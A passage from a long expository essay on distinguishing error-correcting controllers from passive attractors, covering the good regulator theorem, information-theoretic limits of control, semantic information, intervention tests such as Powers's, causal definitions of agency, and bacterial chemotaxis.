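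These agents "contain" a model only in the sense that someone who can put any question to them can calculate the transition probabilities from their answers. Richens and colleagues say that this does not show that the agents use a model to plan. The theorem applies to any policy, whatever its internal structure, so it would also apply to a lookup table that listed the correct action for every goal and history. The theorem thus gives a demanding behavioural test that can't be applied to balls and thermostats, but it does not settle whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like structure.

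### What a thermostat believes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept these examples but still prove that every good regulator has a model, by redefining "having a model". Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can assign beliefs to its states that change as a reasonable person's would, though some of these beliefs are trivial.

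In a simplified thermostat example, the room's temperature is a whole number of degrees that rises by one in each step while the heater is on and falls by one while it is off. After each step the thermostat reads the temperature. It switches the heater off at 21 °C or above, switches it on at 19 °C or below, and otherwise leaves the switch alone. The good set $G$ contains every combination of switch position and temperature in which the room is at 19, 20 or 21 °C.

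If the heater is on at 19 °C, the system runs through the cycle

$$(\text{on},19)\to(\text{on},20)\to(\text{off},21)\to(\text{off},20)\to(\text{on},19).$$

These four combinations form a regulating set $K$. Virgo and colleagues call a set regulating if it is not empty, lies within the good set, and is forward-closed, meaning that a system that starts in it never leaves. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

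To find the thermostat's beliefs, we list the temperatures that occur in $K$ with each position of the switch. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. In general, if $x$ is a state of the agent and $y$ a state of its environment, the belief map is

$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in K\}.$$

The normative map $\phi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in G\}$ gives the environment states that the agent "wants" when it is in state $x$. These are 19, 20 and 21 °C for both positions of the switch.

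The beliefs must be consistent from one step to the next. A person who knew the room was 19 or 20 °C with the heater on would expect 20 or 21 °C next. If the reading was 21 °C, they would rule out 20 °C. The thermostat switches off at that reading, and its new belief, "20 or 21 °C", is correct but less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow this because they require only that a new belief include every possibility compatible with the old belief, the action and the reading. It may include others too.

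The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator, with good set $G$ and regulating set $K$, exactly when the beliefs are consistent, every belief $\psi(x)$ is contained in the corresponding $\phi(x)$, and at least one belief is not empty.

The proof matches these conditions with the three that define a regulating set. $K$ lies within $G$ exactly when every $\psi(x)$ lies within $\phi(x)$, and $K$ is not empty exactly when some $\psi(x)$ is not empty. $K$ is forward-closed exactly when every move from a state $(x,y)$ in $K$ leads to a state $(x',y')$ that is also in $K$, which means that $y'$ is in $\psi(x')$. The possible values of $y'$ are the environment states compatible with the old belief, the action and the reading, so this condition is the rule for consistent beliefs.

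The definition of a good regulator is very broad. Virgo and colleagues give the basin of attraction of a fixed point as an example of a forward-closed set, so a basin can serve as a regulating set if it lies within the good set. For a ball in a bowl, we can treat the bowl as the agent and the ball as its environment, and call every state in the basin good. The bowl is then a good regulator, even though it has only one state and the only belief we attribute to it is that the ball is somewhere in the basin. The definition doesn't even require the system to return after a push. A ball balanced on top of a dome stays there if nothing disturbs it, so that single state is a regulating set and the dome is also a good regulator.

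Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop whose job is to hold a door open. It has one state, does nothing and counts as a good regulator. Its belief is always that the door is somewhere in the regulating set, however complicated that set is. They call this model trivial because it does not depend on what happens to the doorstop, and they do not recommend taking it seriously. The room with the jammed heater gives the same result if we choose 35 °C as the good temperature and the weather is constant. The internal model principle covers this broken thermostat but not the working one. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers both, but attributes changing beliefs only to the working one.

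At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues place a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Each clue changes the detective's beliefs, which affect which clue the detective looks for next. They call such an agent highly "intertwined" with its environment, because its success relies on complex feedback between its own state and the world's. They expect many systems of interest to lie between the doorstop and the detective.

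This is a promising way to separate error-correcting control from passive attractors, but so far it has no measure, and Virgo and colleagues say only that much more remains to be said about it. A measure would have to count only the beliefs that affect what the agent does. The doorstop has one belief and the thermostat has two. If we add a memory that stores the latest reading and is connected to nothing else, the thermostat has three beliefs, each naming an exact temperature, but it heats the room just as before.

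Even that might not exclude every passive device. Once a tuned vibration absorber has settled, an observer can infer the current external push on the machine from the position and velocity of the absorber's swinging weight. The observer can therefore assign the absorber a belief about the push that changes from moment to moment, and the weight's motion also produces the force that keeps the machine still.

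## Does correcting errors require information?

A marble is equally likely to be at any of four positions, numbered 1 to 4, around the edge of a turntable, so the entropy of its position is 2 bits. If someone tilts the turntable towards position 1, the marble rolls there from wherever it was. The entropy falls by 2 bits without anyone having to find out where the marble was. Similarly, a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, and nobody has to locate it first.

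Now suppose one can only rotate the turntable by quarter-turns. A rotation chosen in advance keeps the four possible positions distinct, so the entropy stays at 2 bits. Someone who looks first can bring the marble to position 1 every time. Someone who learns only whether the marble is in the half with positions 1 and 2 or the half with 3 and 4 can leave the turntable alone or rotate it half a turn, so that the marble ends up at 1 or 2, and this one bit of information reduces the entropy by one bit.

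### A limit on what sensing can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that no controller can get a better rate than this. Let $X$ be the state of the plant before the controller acts, $X'$ the state afterwards and $C$ the action. The mutual information between the plant and the action is

$$I(X;C)=H(X)-H(X\mid C),$$

where $H(X\mid C)$ is the average uncertainty about the plant's original state that remains for someone who knows which action the controller took. If the controller rotates the turntable by half a turn, the marble must have been at 3 or 4, which leaves 1 bit of the original 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A controller that takes no account of the plant has a mutual information of zero.

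Let $D$ be the largest entropy reduction that any single action can achieve without sensing. The theorem states that

$$H(X)-H(X')\le D+I(X;C).$$

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), proved the theorem in a few steps. When the controller takes a particular action $c$, the plant's state has a distribution conditional on $c$, and the action can lower the entropy of that distribution by at most $D$. Averaging over all actions gives $H(X'\mid C)\ge H(X\mid C)-D$. Not knowing the action can't reduce uncertainty about the final state, so $H(X')\ge H(X'\mid C)$. Combining the two inequalities and subtracting from $H(X)$ gives the theorem.

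The proof works only if $D$ is the limit for every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose there are two actions. The first sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. The second sends 3 and 4 to state 1, but moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. If all four states are equally likely, either action alone reduces the entropy by half a bit. A controller that senses which pair the state belongs to can always reach state 1, a reduction of 2 bits. One bit of information therefore seems to have added 1.5 bits of reduction. But if the plant had been equally likely to start in state 1 or 2, the first action alone would have removed one bit. So $D$ is 1, and the controller's 2-bit reduction equals the theorem's limit of $D$ plus one bit of information.

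The surplus, $H(X)-H(X')-D$, is a candidate measure of active correction. It is zero for the tilted turntable and 2 bits for the person who looks and rotates. If the surplus is positive, the controller's actions must carry at least that much information about the plant. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, treats the theorem as a step towards solving the agent-like structure problem because an observer can use it to infer something about a policy from its results.

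The converse inference fails because, if tilting is an available action, $D$ is already 2 bits, and a person who looks and rotates has no surplus. Touchette and Lloyd say of a similar example that the controller needs information only because its actions do not dissipate anything. Tilting works because friction turns the marble's energy into heat, and the entropy it loses reappears in the surroundings.

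A controller can also waste information. Suppose the plant's deviation and the sensor's error are independent and follow the same bell curve. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the deviation. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, it replaces the plant's deviation with the sensor's error, so the entropy doesn't change. If it subtracts half the reading, the entropy falls by the full half bit.

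With an unstable plant, the surplus can be positive even if the entropy never falls. Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, a rule that turns a number $x$ between 0 and 1 into $rx(1-x)$ at each step. With $r$ near 3.78, a small range of starting values widens by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. A controller that measures $x$ and slightly adjusts $r$ can hold $x$ near 0.736, but it needs at least 0.59 bits of information per step just to stop the range from growing. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a controller whose sensor had limited resolution came close to this minimum. A controller whose sensor had random noise needed considerably more accuracy than the minimum implies.

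### Requisite variety and the weather

For a heated room, the surplus depends on what varies. If the weather is constant and only the room's starting temperature varies, the heater with the jammed switch brings the room to 35 °C from every starting temperature. It reduces the entropy about as much as a working thermostat does, so the thermostat has no surplus.

The result is different if the weather varies. Suppose the outside air is equally likely to be at −5, 0, 5 or 10 °C. The jammed heater keeps the room 30 degrees warmer than outside, so the room settles at 25, 30, 35 or 40 °C. Any other constant heating power also leaves four equally likely temperatures, so $D$ is zero if we treat the outside temperature as $X$ and the room's final temperature as $X'$. A thermostat holds the room near 20 °C in all four cases. If we ignore the half-degree swings, it removes 2 bits of entropy and has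 a surplus of 2 bits.

The theorem then requires the heater's average power to carry 2 bits of information about the weather. It does, because the heater averages 2,500, 2,000, 1,500 or 1,000 watts, depending on the outside temperature. You can work out the weather from the heating record, much as you can work out a constant push from the running total in integral action.

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby described a related limit, the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states a thing can be in, or the logarithm of that number. If no single response brings different disturbances to the same outcome, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to hold the outcome constant. A heater with only two levels of average power would leave the room with at least two different temperatures across the four kinds of weather. In terms of entropy, the law is $H(X')\ge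 H(X)-H(C)$.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives a stricter limit, because $I(X;C)$ never exceeds $H(C)$. A heater that chose among the four power levels by rolling a four-sided die would have enough variety to hold the room at 20 °C, but its choices would carry no information about the weather.

Neither limit distinguishes a room that is always at 20 °C from one that is always at 35 °C, and neither does Conant and Ashby's criterion for good regulation. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the bound to convex cost functions. One such function, the squared distance from a reference, would distinguish the two rooms.

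### Correlation without sensing

Mutual information can arise without a sensor. A boiler on a timer senses nothing, but its recent activity carries information about the temperature because the house is usually warmer after the boiler has been running. Touchette and Lloyd recognize this problem for controllers that act continuously, and propose counting only the information that the controller's earlier actions do not already explain. The theorem covers a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak, because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, and some strategies may violate it.

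A common cause can also produce mutual information. If the timer turns on the boiler every morning and the sun warms the house every morning, the two events are correlated even if neither affects the other. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) gives this as a reason to measure what happens when someone changes one side of a boundary from outside. Transfer entropy measures how much the environment's present state helps to predict a system's next state when the system's present state is already known. It does not remove the problem, because the environment's state can help to predict the system's next state without causing it.

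### Scrambling the match between system and environment

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) deal with this by breaking the correlation between a system and its environment and observing what the system loses. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that is causally necessary for a system to continue existing.

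The basic procedure starts with a population of systems, each in its own environment, with a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over system and environment states. Replacing this distribution with $p(x)p(y)$ amounts to moving every system into an environment drawn at random. The overall statistics of the systems and of the environments stay the same, but a system's state now carries no information about its environment. The original and scrambled populations then develop for a chosen time. The value of the information is the resulting difference in their viability, a measure of how far the systems still exist.

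Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main measure of viability is low entropy. An organism is alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms, so if its state is spread over many arrangements, it is almost certainly dead. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, because a system can be confined to a narrow range of fatal states.

Rocks swapped between fields lose almost nothing over a year, since they crumble no faster. A hurricane moved to another place with warm water and cool air also loses little in an hour. A bird that has hidden food for the winter and remembers where it is would be much more likely to die within a year if moved to an unfamiliar forest. Scrambling therefore separates the hurricane from the bird, which Heylighen's energy condition could not do, since both are far from equilibrium.

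Scrambling only part of an agent's information shows how much of it matters. In a small simulation by Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food is at one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle with 2.32 bits of information, enough to know exactly where the food is. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it gains nothing from distinguishing the three middle places. Scrambling that distinction leaves 1.37 bits, which is the agent's semantic information. Scrambling all 2.32 bits raises the agent's entropy after five steps by about 22 bits. This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because food supplies energy that lets the agent keep its entropy low by other means.

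Information can also have negative value. In a variant of the simulation, the agent moves away from the food and would do better if its information were scrambled. Unlike a measure of correlation alone, the measure can therefore detect a harmful response to accurate information.

### Foragers and bacteria

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves, refuels by collecting food, and dies when its fuel runs out. It detects food up to four units away, heads straight for it, and can pick it up within one unit. To scramble the forager's information, they added a random error to its heading and simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

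Small errors made hardly any difference. A forager can still reach an item four units away if it heads up to 14.5 degrees to either side of it, because $\sin 14.5^\circ = 1/4$. If all errors within that range are equally likely, the sensor supplies about 3.6 bits of information each time the forager finds a target. Greater precision adds little, but with less, foragers start to miss food and die sooner. This threshold stayed the same at different speeds and for four ways of searching. Foragers with good sensors lived for about 750 time steps on average, 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. By Sowinski and colleagues' formula, a forager that starts with half a tank and heads in a random direction lives only 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts.

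The formula also shows that a forager's need for information depends on its surroundings. A faster forager sweeps a larger area on the same fuel, and above a certain speed it finds enough food by chance to live indefinitely. Its sensor may still guide every turn, but scrambling the readings would no longer kill it. The forager is then like the person who looks and rotates a turntable that could simply be tilted.

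Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, used a more realistic model of how bacteria find food. The simulated bacterium counts the nutrients near it, up to nine. It continues straight ahead as long as the count does not fall, and otherwise moves at random. They varied the counting limit and ran each version 20,000 times. When food was scarce, bacteria that could count to three survived to step 200 at least 90% as often as those that could count to nine. With two or three times as much food, they had to count to four to reach that rate, because a bacterium surrounded by food reaches a low limit quickly and then can't tell whether the amount is rising.

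These results come from simulations, where an experimenter can change a sensor without changing anything else. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes proposals to study semantic information in a chemical flow reactor and in synthetic cells, where it would be harder to scramble the information without disturbing the chemistry.

A thermostat does not need a warm room to exist, so its readings have no semantic information under the original definition. But one can replace survival in that definition with the time the room spends near 20 °C. Suppose half the days are at 5 °C and half at −5 °C, and someone plays each thermostat a recording of the readings from another day. On a 5 °C day, a recording from a −5 °C day would run the heater five-sixths of the time and warm the room to about 30 °C. On a −5 °C day, a recording from a 5 °C day would leave the room at about 10 °C. The readings and the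 weather would each have the same statistics as before, but the room would often be at the wrong temperature. Replacing the readings would not affect the room with the jammed switch.

### Where does the controller end?

Each of these calculations separates the controller from what it controls. If we instead treat the turntable and the person who rotates it as one system, and describe only where the marble starts and finishes, that system moves the marble from any of the four positions to position 1, as a bowl does. The reduction is 2 bits, no information crosses the system's boundary, and the surplus is zero. Likewise, a thermostat and its room, treated as one system in constant weather, simply settle near 20 °C from any starting temperature.

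A passive attractor can count as a controller if we divide the system differently. In the earlier example, either a damped spring or a motor returns a 1 kg mass to zero. A constant force shifts the mass's possible positions and velocities without bringing them closer together, so it can't reduce their entropy. If we treat the mass as the plant and the motor's force as the action, the motor has a surplus because its force depends on the mass's position and velocity. The damped spring exerts the same force as the motor at every moment. If we treat the spring and damper as the controller, they therefore have the same surplus and the same mutual information with the mass, although neither has a sensor.

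Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their results depend on the division between system and environment, the timescale, and the starting distribution. If the system is a person's body, an artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin, is part of the environment, so the environment is observing the system. If we count the device as part of the person, the same measurement becomes an internal process. The timescale matters because moving the birds would hardly affect their survival over the next hour. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) applies the framework to drug delivery design and likewise stresses that the amount of semantic information depends strictly on when one measures it.

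Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the division between system and environment, the timescale and the starting distribution that give the most semantic information, which might allow researchers to detect agents automatically. They leave this for future work, and it is unclear whether it would be enough, because researchers also have to choose what counts as viability. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from within the system, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert say the scientist chooses it. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) avoids the choice by comparing the entire future of the scrambled and unscrambled systems, but it therefore counts every kind of influence, whether or not it helps a system to hold a particular state.

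Touchette and Lloyd's theorem suggests a way to justify one division over another. Calculating $D$ requires knowing what each action would do if the controller took it regardless of the plant's state. An engineer can test this on the motor by disconnecting the position sensor and commanding a steady push of 2 N, which the motor will deliver wherever the mass is. A spring with a fixed anchor can't exert a steady 2 N on a moving mass, because its force changes with its length.

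## Which interventions tell a controller from an attractor?

An experimenter can change the mechanism itself, for example by disconnecting a motor's position sensor. They can also change the plant, its surroundings, or the value at which a controller is meant to hold the plant. The table lists seven interventions and how a passive attractor, such as a ball in a bowl, and a working controller usually respond to each.

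| Intervention | Passive attractor | Error-correcting controller |
|---|---|---|
| Displace the system and let go | Returns from anywhere in its basin | Returns from anywhere within its range |
| Put an obstacle in the way | Stops at the obstacle | Gets past it if it has another means |
| Apply a lasting disturbance | Comes to rest somewhere else | Acts harder, and may remove the shift completely |
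| Block the sensor or cut the power | Has no sensor, and may need no power | Stops correcting |
| Replay recorded actions without feedback | Has no separate actions to record | Fails when circumstances have changed |
| Move the reference | Has no reference | Goes to the new value |
| Change what actions do | Has no separate actions to change | Compensates for a weaker effect, but not for a reversed one unless it can learn |

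Each test can give a false positive, when a system without a controller responds as a controller would, or a false negative, when a system with a controller does not respond that way.

### Displacements, obstacles and lasting disturbances

Displacement gives the most false positives, because every attractor recovers from a push that leaves it in its basin. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, considers where the energy for the return comes from. A pendulum swings back with the energy of the push, whereas an animal resists a push with energy from its food. This criterion excludes the pendulum but not the room with the jammed switch, which uses mains power.

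A displacement can also be too large or too sudden for a controller to correct. A cuttlefish catches prey by shooting out its tentacles, and if an experimenter pulls the prey away just after the strike begins, the tentacles miss. Yin objects that this reveals little, since any controller fails when a disturbance exceeds its capacity. For example, a pigeon in a hurricane may move much like a rock of the same mass. The cuttlefish may have no feedback during the strike, or its feedback may be too slow, and the miss doesn't show which.

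An obstacle tests whether a system can reach the same end another way. The test gives a false positive for a stream, which flows round a boulder and continues downhill. A thermostat with a broken heater produces a false negative, because it can't switch to another source of heat.

A lasting disturbance is more informative, but the calculations with springs and motors showed that it can also mislead. A motor without memory gives way to a steady force exactly as a spring does, while a marble in a V-shaped groove does not move at all. Another false positive is a large tank of wax that melts at 20 °C, which would keep a room near that temperature in cold weather because wax gives off heat as it solidifies. The tank has no sensor, and it would stop working once all the wax was solid.

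### Blocking the sensor and replaying the actions

Cutting the power stops both the thermostat and the heater with the jammed switch from heating the room, so it doesn't distinguish them. Blocking the sensor is a more specific test, provided the experimenter knows which part is the sensor and whether there are others. Covering a car's speedometer would not stop a driver from keeping a fairly steady speed, because drivers also hear the engine and see the road. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, mentions a musician with absolute pitch who claimed to hold a car's speed by keeping the engine at the same note.

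Blocking a sensor can also produce a false positive. Suppose a heater runs at constant power but has a safety cut-out that turns it off if its casing overheats. A lamp shining on the cut-out would make the room go cold, as a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor would, even though this heater does not regulate the room's temperature.

Nikolai Bernstein, who studied human movement, described the replay test in 1935. Yin explains that a body's movement depends on the wind, the ground and the load as well as on the commands that reach the muscles, so repeating the commands does not repeat the movement. If the nerve signals from one walk home could be played back the next day, they would not take the walker home again. Bernstein wrote that a trained runner's steps are alike because the senses keep correcting them, and that ten identical sets of commands would produce ten different, ugly steps.

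The test needs a change in circumstances between recording and playback. For the thermostat, one could record when the heater switches on and off on a day when the outside air is at 5 °C. Playing the recording back on a −5 °C day would leave the room too cold, just as replaying the sensor's readings would. But on another 5 °C day, the room would settle near 20 °C from any starting temperature, because a heater that averages 1,500 watts makes 20 °C a passive attractor.

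Even then, a spring can produce a false positive. Suppose we record the force that the spring and damper exert on the 1 kg mass as it returns from 1 m, and then apply the same force to a free mass that starts at 1.1 m. That mass moves the same distance, so it stops 10 cm short of the target. We would get the same result if we had recorded the motor's force. Replay shows that the force has to depend on the position, but not that anything measures the position.

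### Moving the reference

Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 °C raises the room's temperature without altering the room, the heater or the weather. The dial sets the thermostat's reference directly, but Yin notes that experimenters can influence an animal's references only indirectly, for instance by depriving it of something it needs.

Illness sometimes moves the reference instead. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes a fever as a temporary rise in the temperature that the body defends. While the fever is developing, a person at 38 °C feels cold, shivers and reaches for blankets. After it breaks, the same person at 38 °C sweats. The response reverses because the error has changed sign. An infected desert iguana, which can't warm itself from within, develops a fever by moving closer to a lamp.

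Passive systems can appear to have a movable reference. Moving a spring's anchor half a metre moves the resting place of the mass by half a metre. The person who moves the anchor also supplies the energy that pulls the mass, whereas turning a thermostat's dial takes almost no effort. But a heater without a thermostat may have a power knob that is just as easy to turn. With the outside air at 5 °C, turning the knob from 3,000 watts to 1,500 would lower the room's temperature from 35 °C to 20 °C. The missing sensor would become apparent only when the outside temperature changed and the room's temperature changed with it.

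### Changing what actions do

Replacing the 3,000-watt heater with a 2,000-watt one reduces the heat supplied while the switch is closed. When it is 5 °C outside, a working thermostat keeps the smaller heater on three-quarters of the time instead of half, and the room stays near 20 °C. If the switch is jammed closed, the room cools from 35 °C to 25 °C.

If someone replaces the heater with a 3,000-watt cooler, the room with the jammed switch and the room with the working thermostat both fall to −25 °C. The thermostat turns the cooler on when the temperature drops below 19.5 °C and never turns it off. It can correct for a change in the size of its effect but not for a change in the direction of that effect. A severe version of the test therefore fails to identify the thermostat as a controller, although a mild version does.

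Some responses in animals are equally inflexible. Yin points out that if sweating somehow heated a room, people would still sweat. In an experiment Yin describes, pigeons learned to peck at a key that lit up before food arrived, although pecking did nothing to bring the food. The experimenter then cancelled the food whenever a pigeon pecked, and the pigeons went on pecking. Yin contrasts this with an ability to learn to push or pull a door, depending on which opens it.

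Frogs whose spinal cord had been cut off from the brain showed more flexibility when the change was milder. In 1980, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman put an irritant on such a frog's forelimb, and the frog wiped it off with a hindlimb. When the experimenters moved the forelimb, the frog wiped at the irritant's new location, although the signal came from the same patch of skin. The spinal cord must therefore use information about where the forelimb is. This does not prove error correction, because the cord might compute the right movement in advance and never adjust it.

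### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William T. Powers, an engineer and physicist who began applying control theory to behaviour in the 1950s, developed a general test that uses lasting disturbances. An experimenter can carry it out as follows.

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Choose a disturbance that would change this variable if nothing opposed it, and that is weak and slow enough for the system to counter. Work out how large the change would be.
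3. Apply the disturbance and measure the variable. If it changes as much as expected, reject the guess.
4. If it changes much less, find out what opposed the disturbance, and then try other disturbances and rival guesses.

The method is meant to separate what a creature is trying to achieve from the side effects of its behaviour. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of Mr Smith, who is walking down the street. He is getting exercise, wearing out his shoes and approaching a shop that sells newspapers, and just watching him would not show which of these matters to him. If he declines a lift, he may be walking for the exercise. If he hears that the shop has sold out but a machine in the other direction still has papers, and he turns round, he probably wants a newspaper.

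Yin applied the test to six hungry rats that pressed a lever for food pellets. The number of presses needed for a pellet varied at random around an average, which Yin raised from 5 to 10 and then to 20. The rats pressed faster as the average rose, and earned pellets at a nearly constant rate. If they had kept pressing at their original rate, they would have earned only a quarter as many pellets at the end as at the beginning. Yin concludes that the rats were controlling the rate of reward, and notes that they could not continue to do so if the required number rose beyond what a rat can manage.

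The result fits Yin's interpretation, but it may have another explanation. Suppose a rat takes 10 seconds to eat a pellet and presses four times a second whenever it isn't eating. Raising the requirement from 5 presses per pellet to 20 would triple its overall rate of pressing, from about 27 presses a minute to 80, but its pellets would fall only from 5.3 a minute to 4. This rat has no preferred rate of reward. Its pellet rate changes little because it spends most of its time eating. Measuring how fast the rats press when they are not eating would help decide between the two explanations.

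Powers's test is better at identifying what a controller controls than at showing that a system has a controller. A sideways push moves a ball in a steep bowl much less than it would move the ball on a flat table, so the ball passes step 3. In step 4 the experimenter finds that the wall of the bowl opposed the push, but still has to decide whether the wall is a controller.

### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

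Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* on the last intervention in the table. They count a system as an agent when it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

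Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it reaches the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70,$$

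and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, these probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

To turn this idea into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Each of these three variables also has a mechanism, the rule for how it depends on its causes. Here the mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the probable location of the cheese. The experimenter then takes three steps.

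1. Change one variable or mechanism at a time while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow if the remaining one responds.
2. Examine each arrow from one mechanism to another, say from that of $W$ to that of $V$. Call the arrow terminal if $V$'s mechanism still responds when $W$ can no longer affect anything else, but stops responding when $V$ can no longer affect anything else.
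3. For each terminal arrow, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility, meaning something that the agent values for its own sake.

The arrow from the location of the cheese to the mouse's decision rule is terminal, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut off. The mouse would stop responding to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affected where it went. The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. By this procedure, the mouse wants the cheese, and its position is only a means of getting it.

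Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. The strongest is that agents choose optimally after every change, so they must know about each one. The mouse could learn about a change through repeated trials on the altered ice, but it could not adapt to a change made in a single trial. Another assumption excludes some cases with several agents, and the procedure wrongly labels a person and a robot that share one goal as a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the graph leaves out the mouse's choice, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the decision.

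By this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a heater that cools. A weaker heater would change its behaviour but not its rule for switching. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a device that cools. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The training process counts as an agent, since retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but a finished policy that can no longer learn generally does not. They think this helps explain where simple agents get their goal-directedness.

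The definition can distinguish a lucky fit from an adaptive one, but it does not distinguish controllers from passive attractors. A thermostat considered without its design process fails the definition, and so does a ball in a bowl. If the design process counts, passive devices can also meet the definition, because an engineer would have chosen a different spring for a tuned vibration absorber if the machine had run at another speed.

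### How bacteria adapt to a constant signal

Bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards or away from chemicals, is a good case for checking these tests because biologists know the mechanism in detail. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant rises, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards the source last longer. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier value within a few minutes. According to the lecture *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis*, *E. coli* can respond to attractants over a 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

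The cell's receptors detect the attractant, and their activity determines how often the cell tumbles. As Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, explain, the enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. The tags make the receptors more active, while the attractant makes them less active. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler showed in 1997 how this could produce precise adaptation without finely tuned quantities. In a simplified version of their model, CheR adds tags at a constant rate $r$, and CheB removes them only from active receptors. If $m$ is the amount of tagging, $a$ the receptors' activity and $b$ the strength of CheB, then

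$$\frac{dm}{dt}=r-ba.$$

The tagging can stay constant only if $a=r/b$. The attractant's concentration does not appear in this formula, so the activity returns to the same value at any constant concentration within the model's range. The equation also shows that $m$ adds up over time the difference between $r/b$ and the actual activity. Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), identified this as integral action. The preprint *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) likewise describes the methyl groups as the cell's store of the accumulated error.

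Suppose activity equals tagging minus the effect of the attractant, with $r=0.5$ and $b=1$ per minute. The resting activity is then 0.5. If extra attractant suddenly lowers activity to 0.3, activity recovers to 0.49 after three minutes, by which time tagging has risen by 0.19. The tags record the extra attractant, much as the running total in the motor's computer recorded a steady push.

If the cell makes half as much CheR, the resting activity falls to 0.25, but the activity still returns to 0.25 after every change in concentration. With twice as much CheB, the resting activity is also 0.25 and the recovery is twice as fast. The model therefore predicts that changing the amounts of these enzymes will alter the resting level and the speed of adaptation but not its precision. When Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) varied the concentrations of the chemotaxis proteins in living cells, the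 steady behaviour and the adaptation time changed strongly but the precision did not.

This is strong evidence for feedback because it combines a lasting disturbance with changes to the mechanism. A cell could also cancel the effect of an attractant by producing an equal and opposite response in advance, but if the amount of one protein changed, the two would usually no longer cancel. A test that required an exact return could still miss real controllers. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells and that a nearly complete return may be good enough.

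But finding the controlled variable does not reveal the bacterium's goal. The feedback holds the receptors' activity constant, and if that activity never departed from its reference level, the cell would tumble at the same rate everywhere and never find food. The cell navigates during the minutes before the feedback has fully corrected a change in activity. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that returning to a resting level keeps the cell sensitive over a wide range of signals, but that this does not settle how other properties, such as the speed of adaptation, affect navigation. If we applied Powers's test to the tumbling rate and took the result as the cell's purpose, we would mistake maintaining a sensor for searching for food.

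### Scores for persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea measured how *E. coli* and a person approach a goal. They define persistence as

$$P=\frac{G/N-R}{1-R},$$

where $N$ is the number of moves, $G$ is the number of moves towards the goal, and $R$ is the proportion of moves towards the goal that one would expect from random movement. A system that always moves towards its goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. To measure plasticity, they plot the length of each path against the starting distance from the goal and fit a straight line with slope $S$. Plasticity is $Q=1/S$, which equals 1 if every path is direct.

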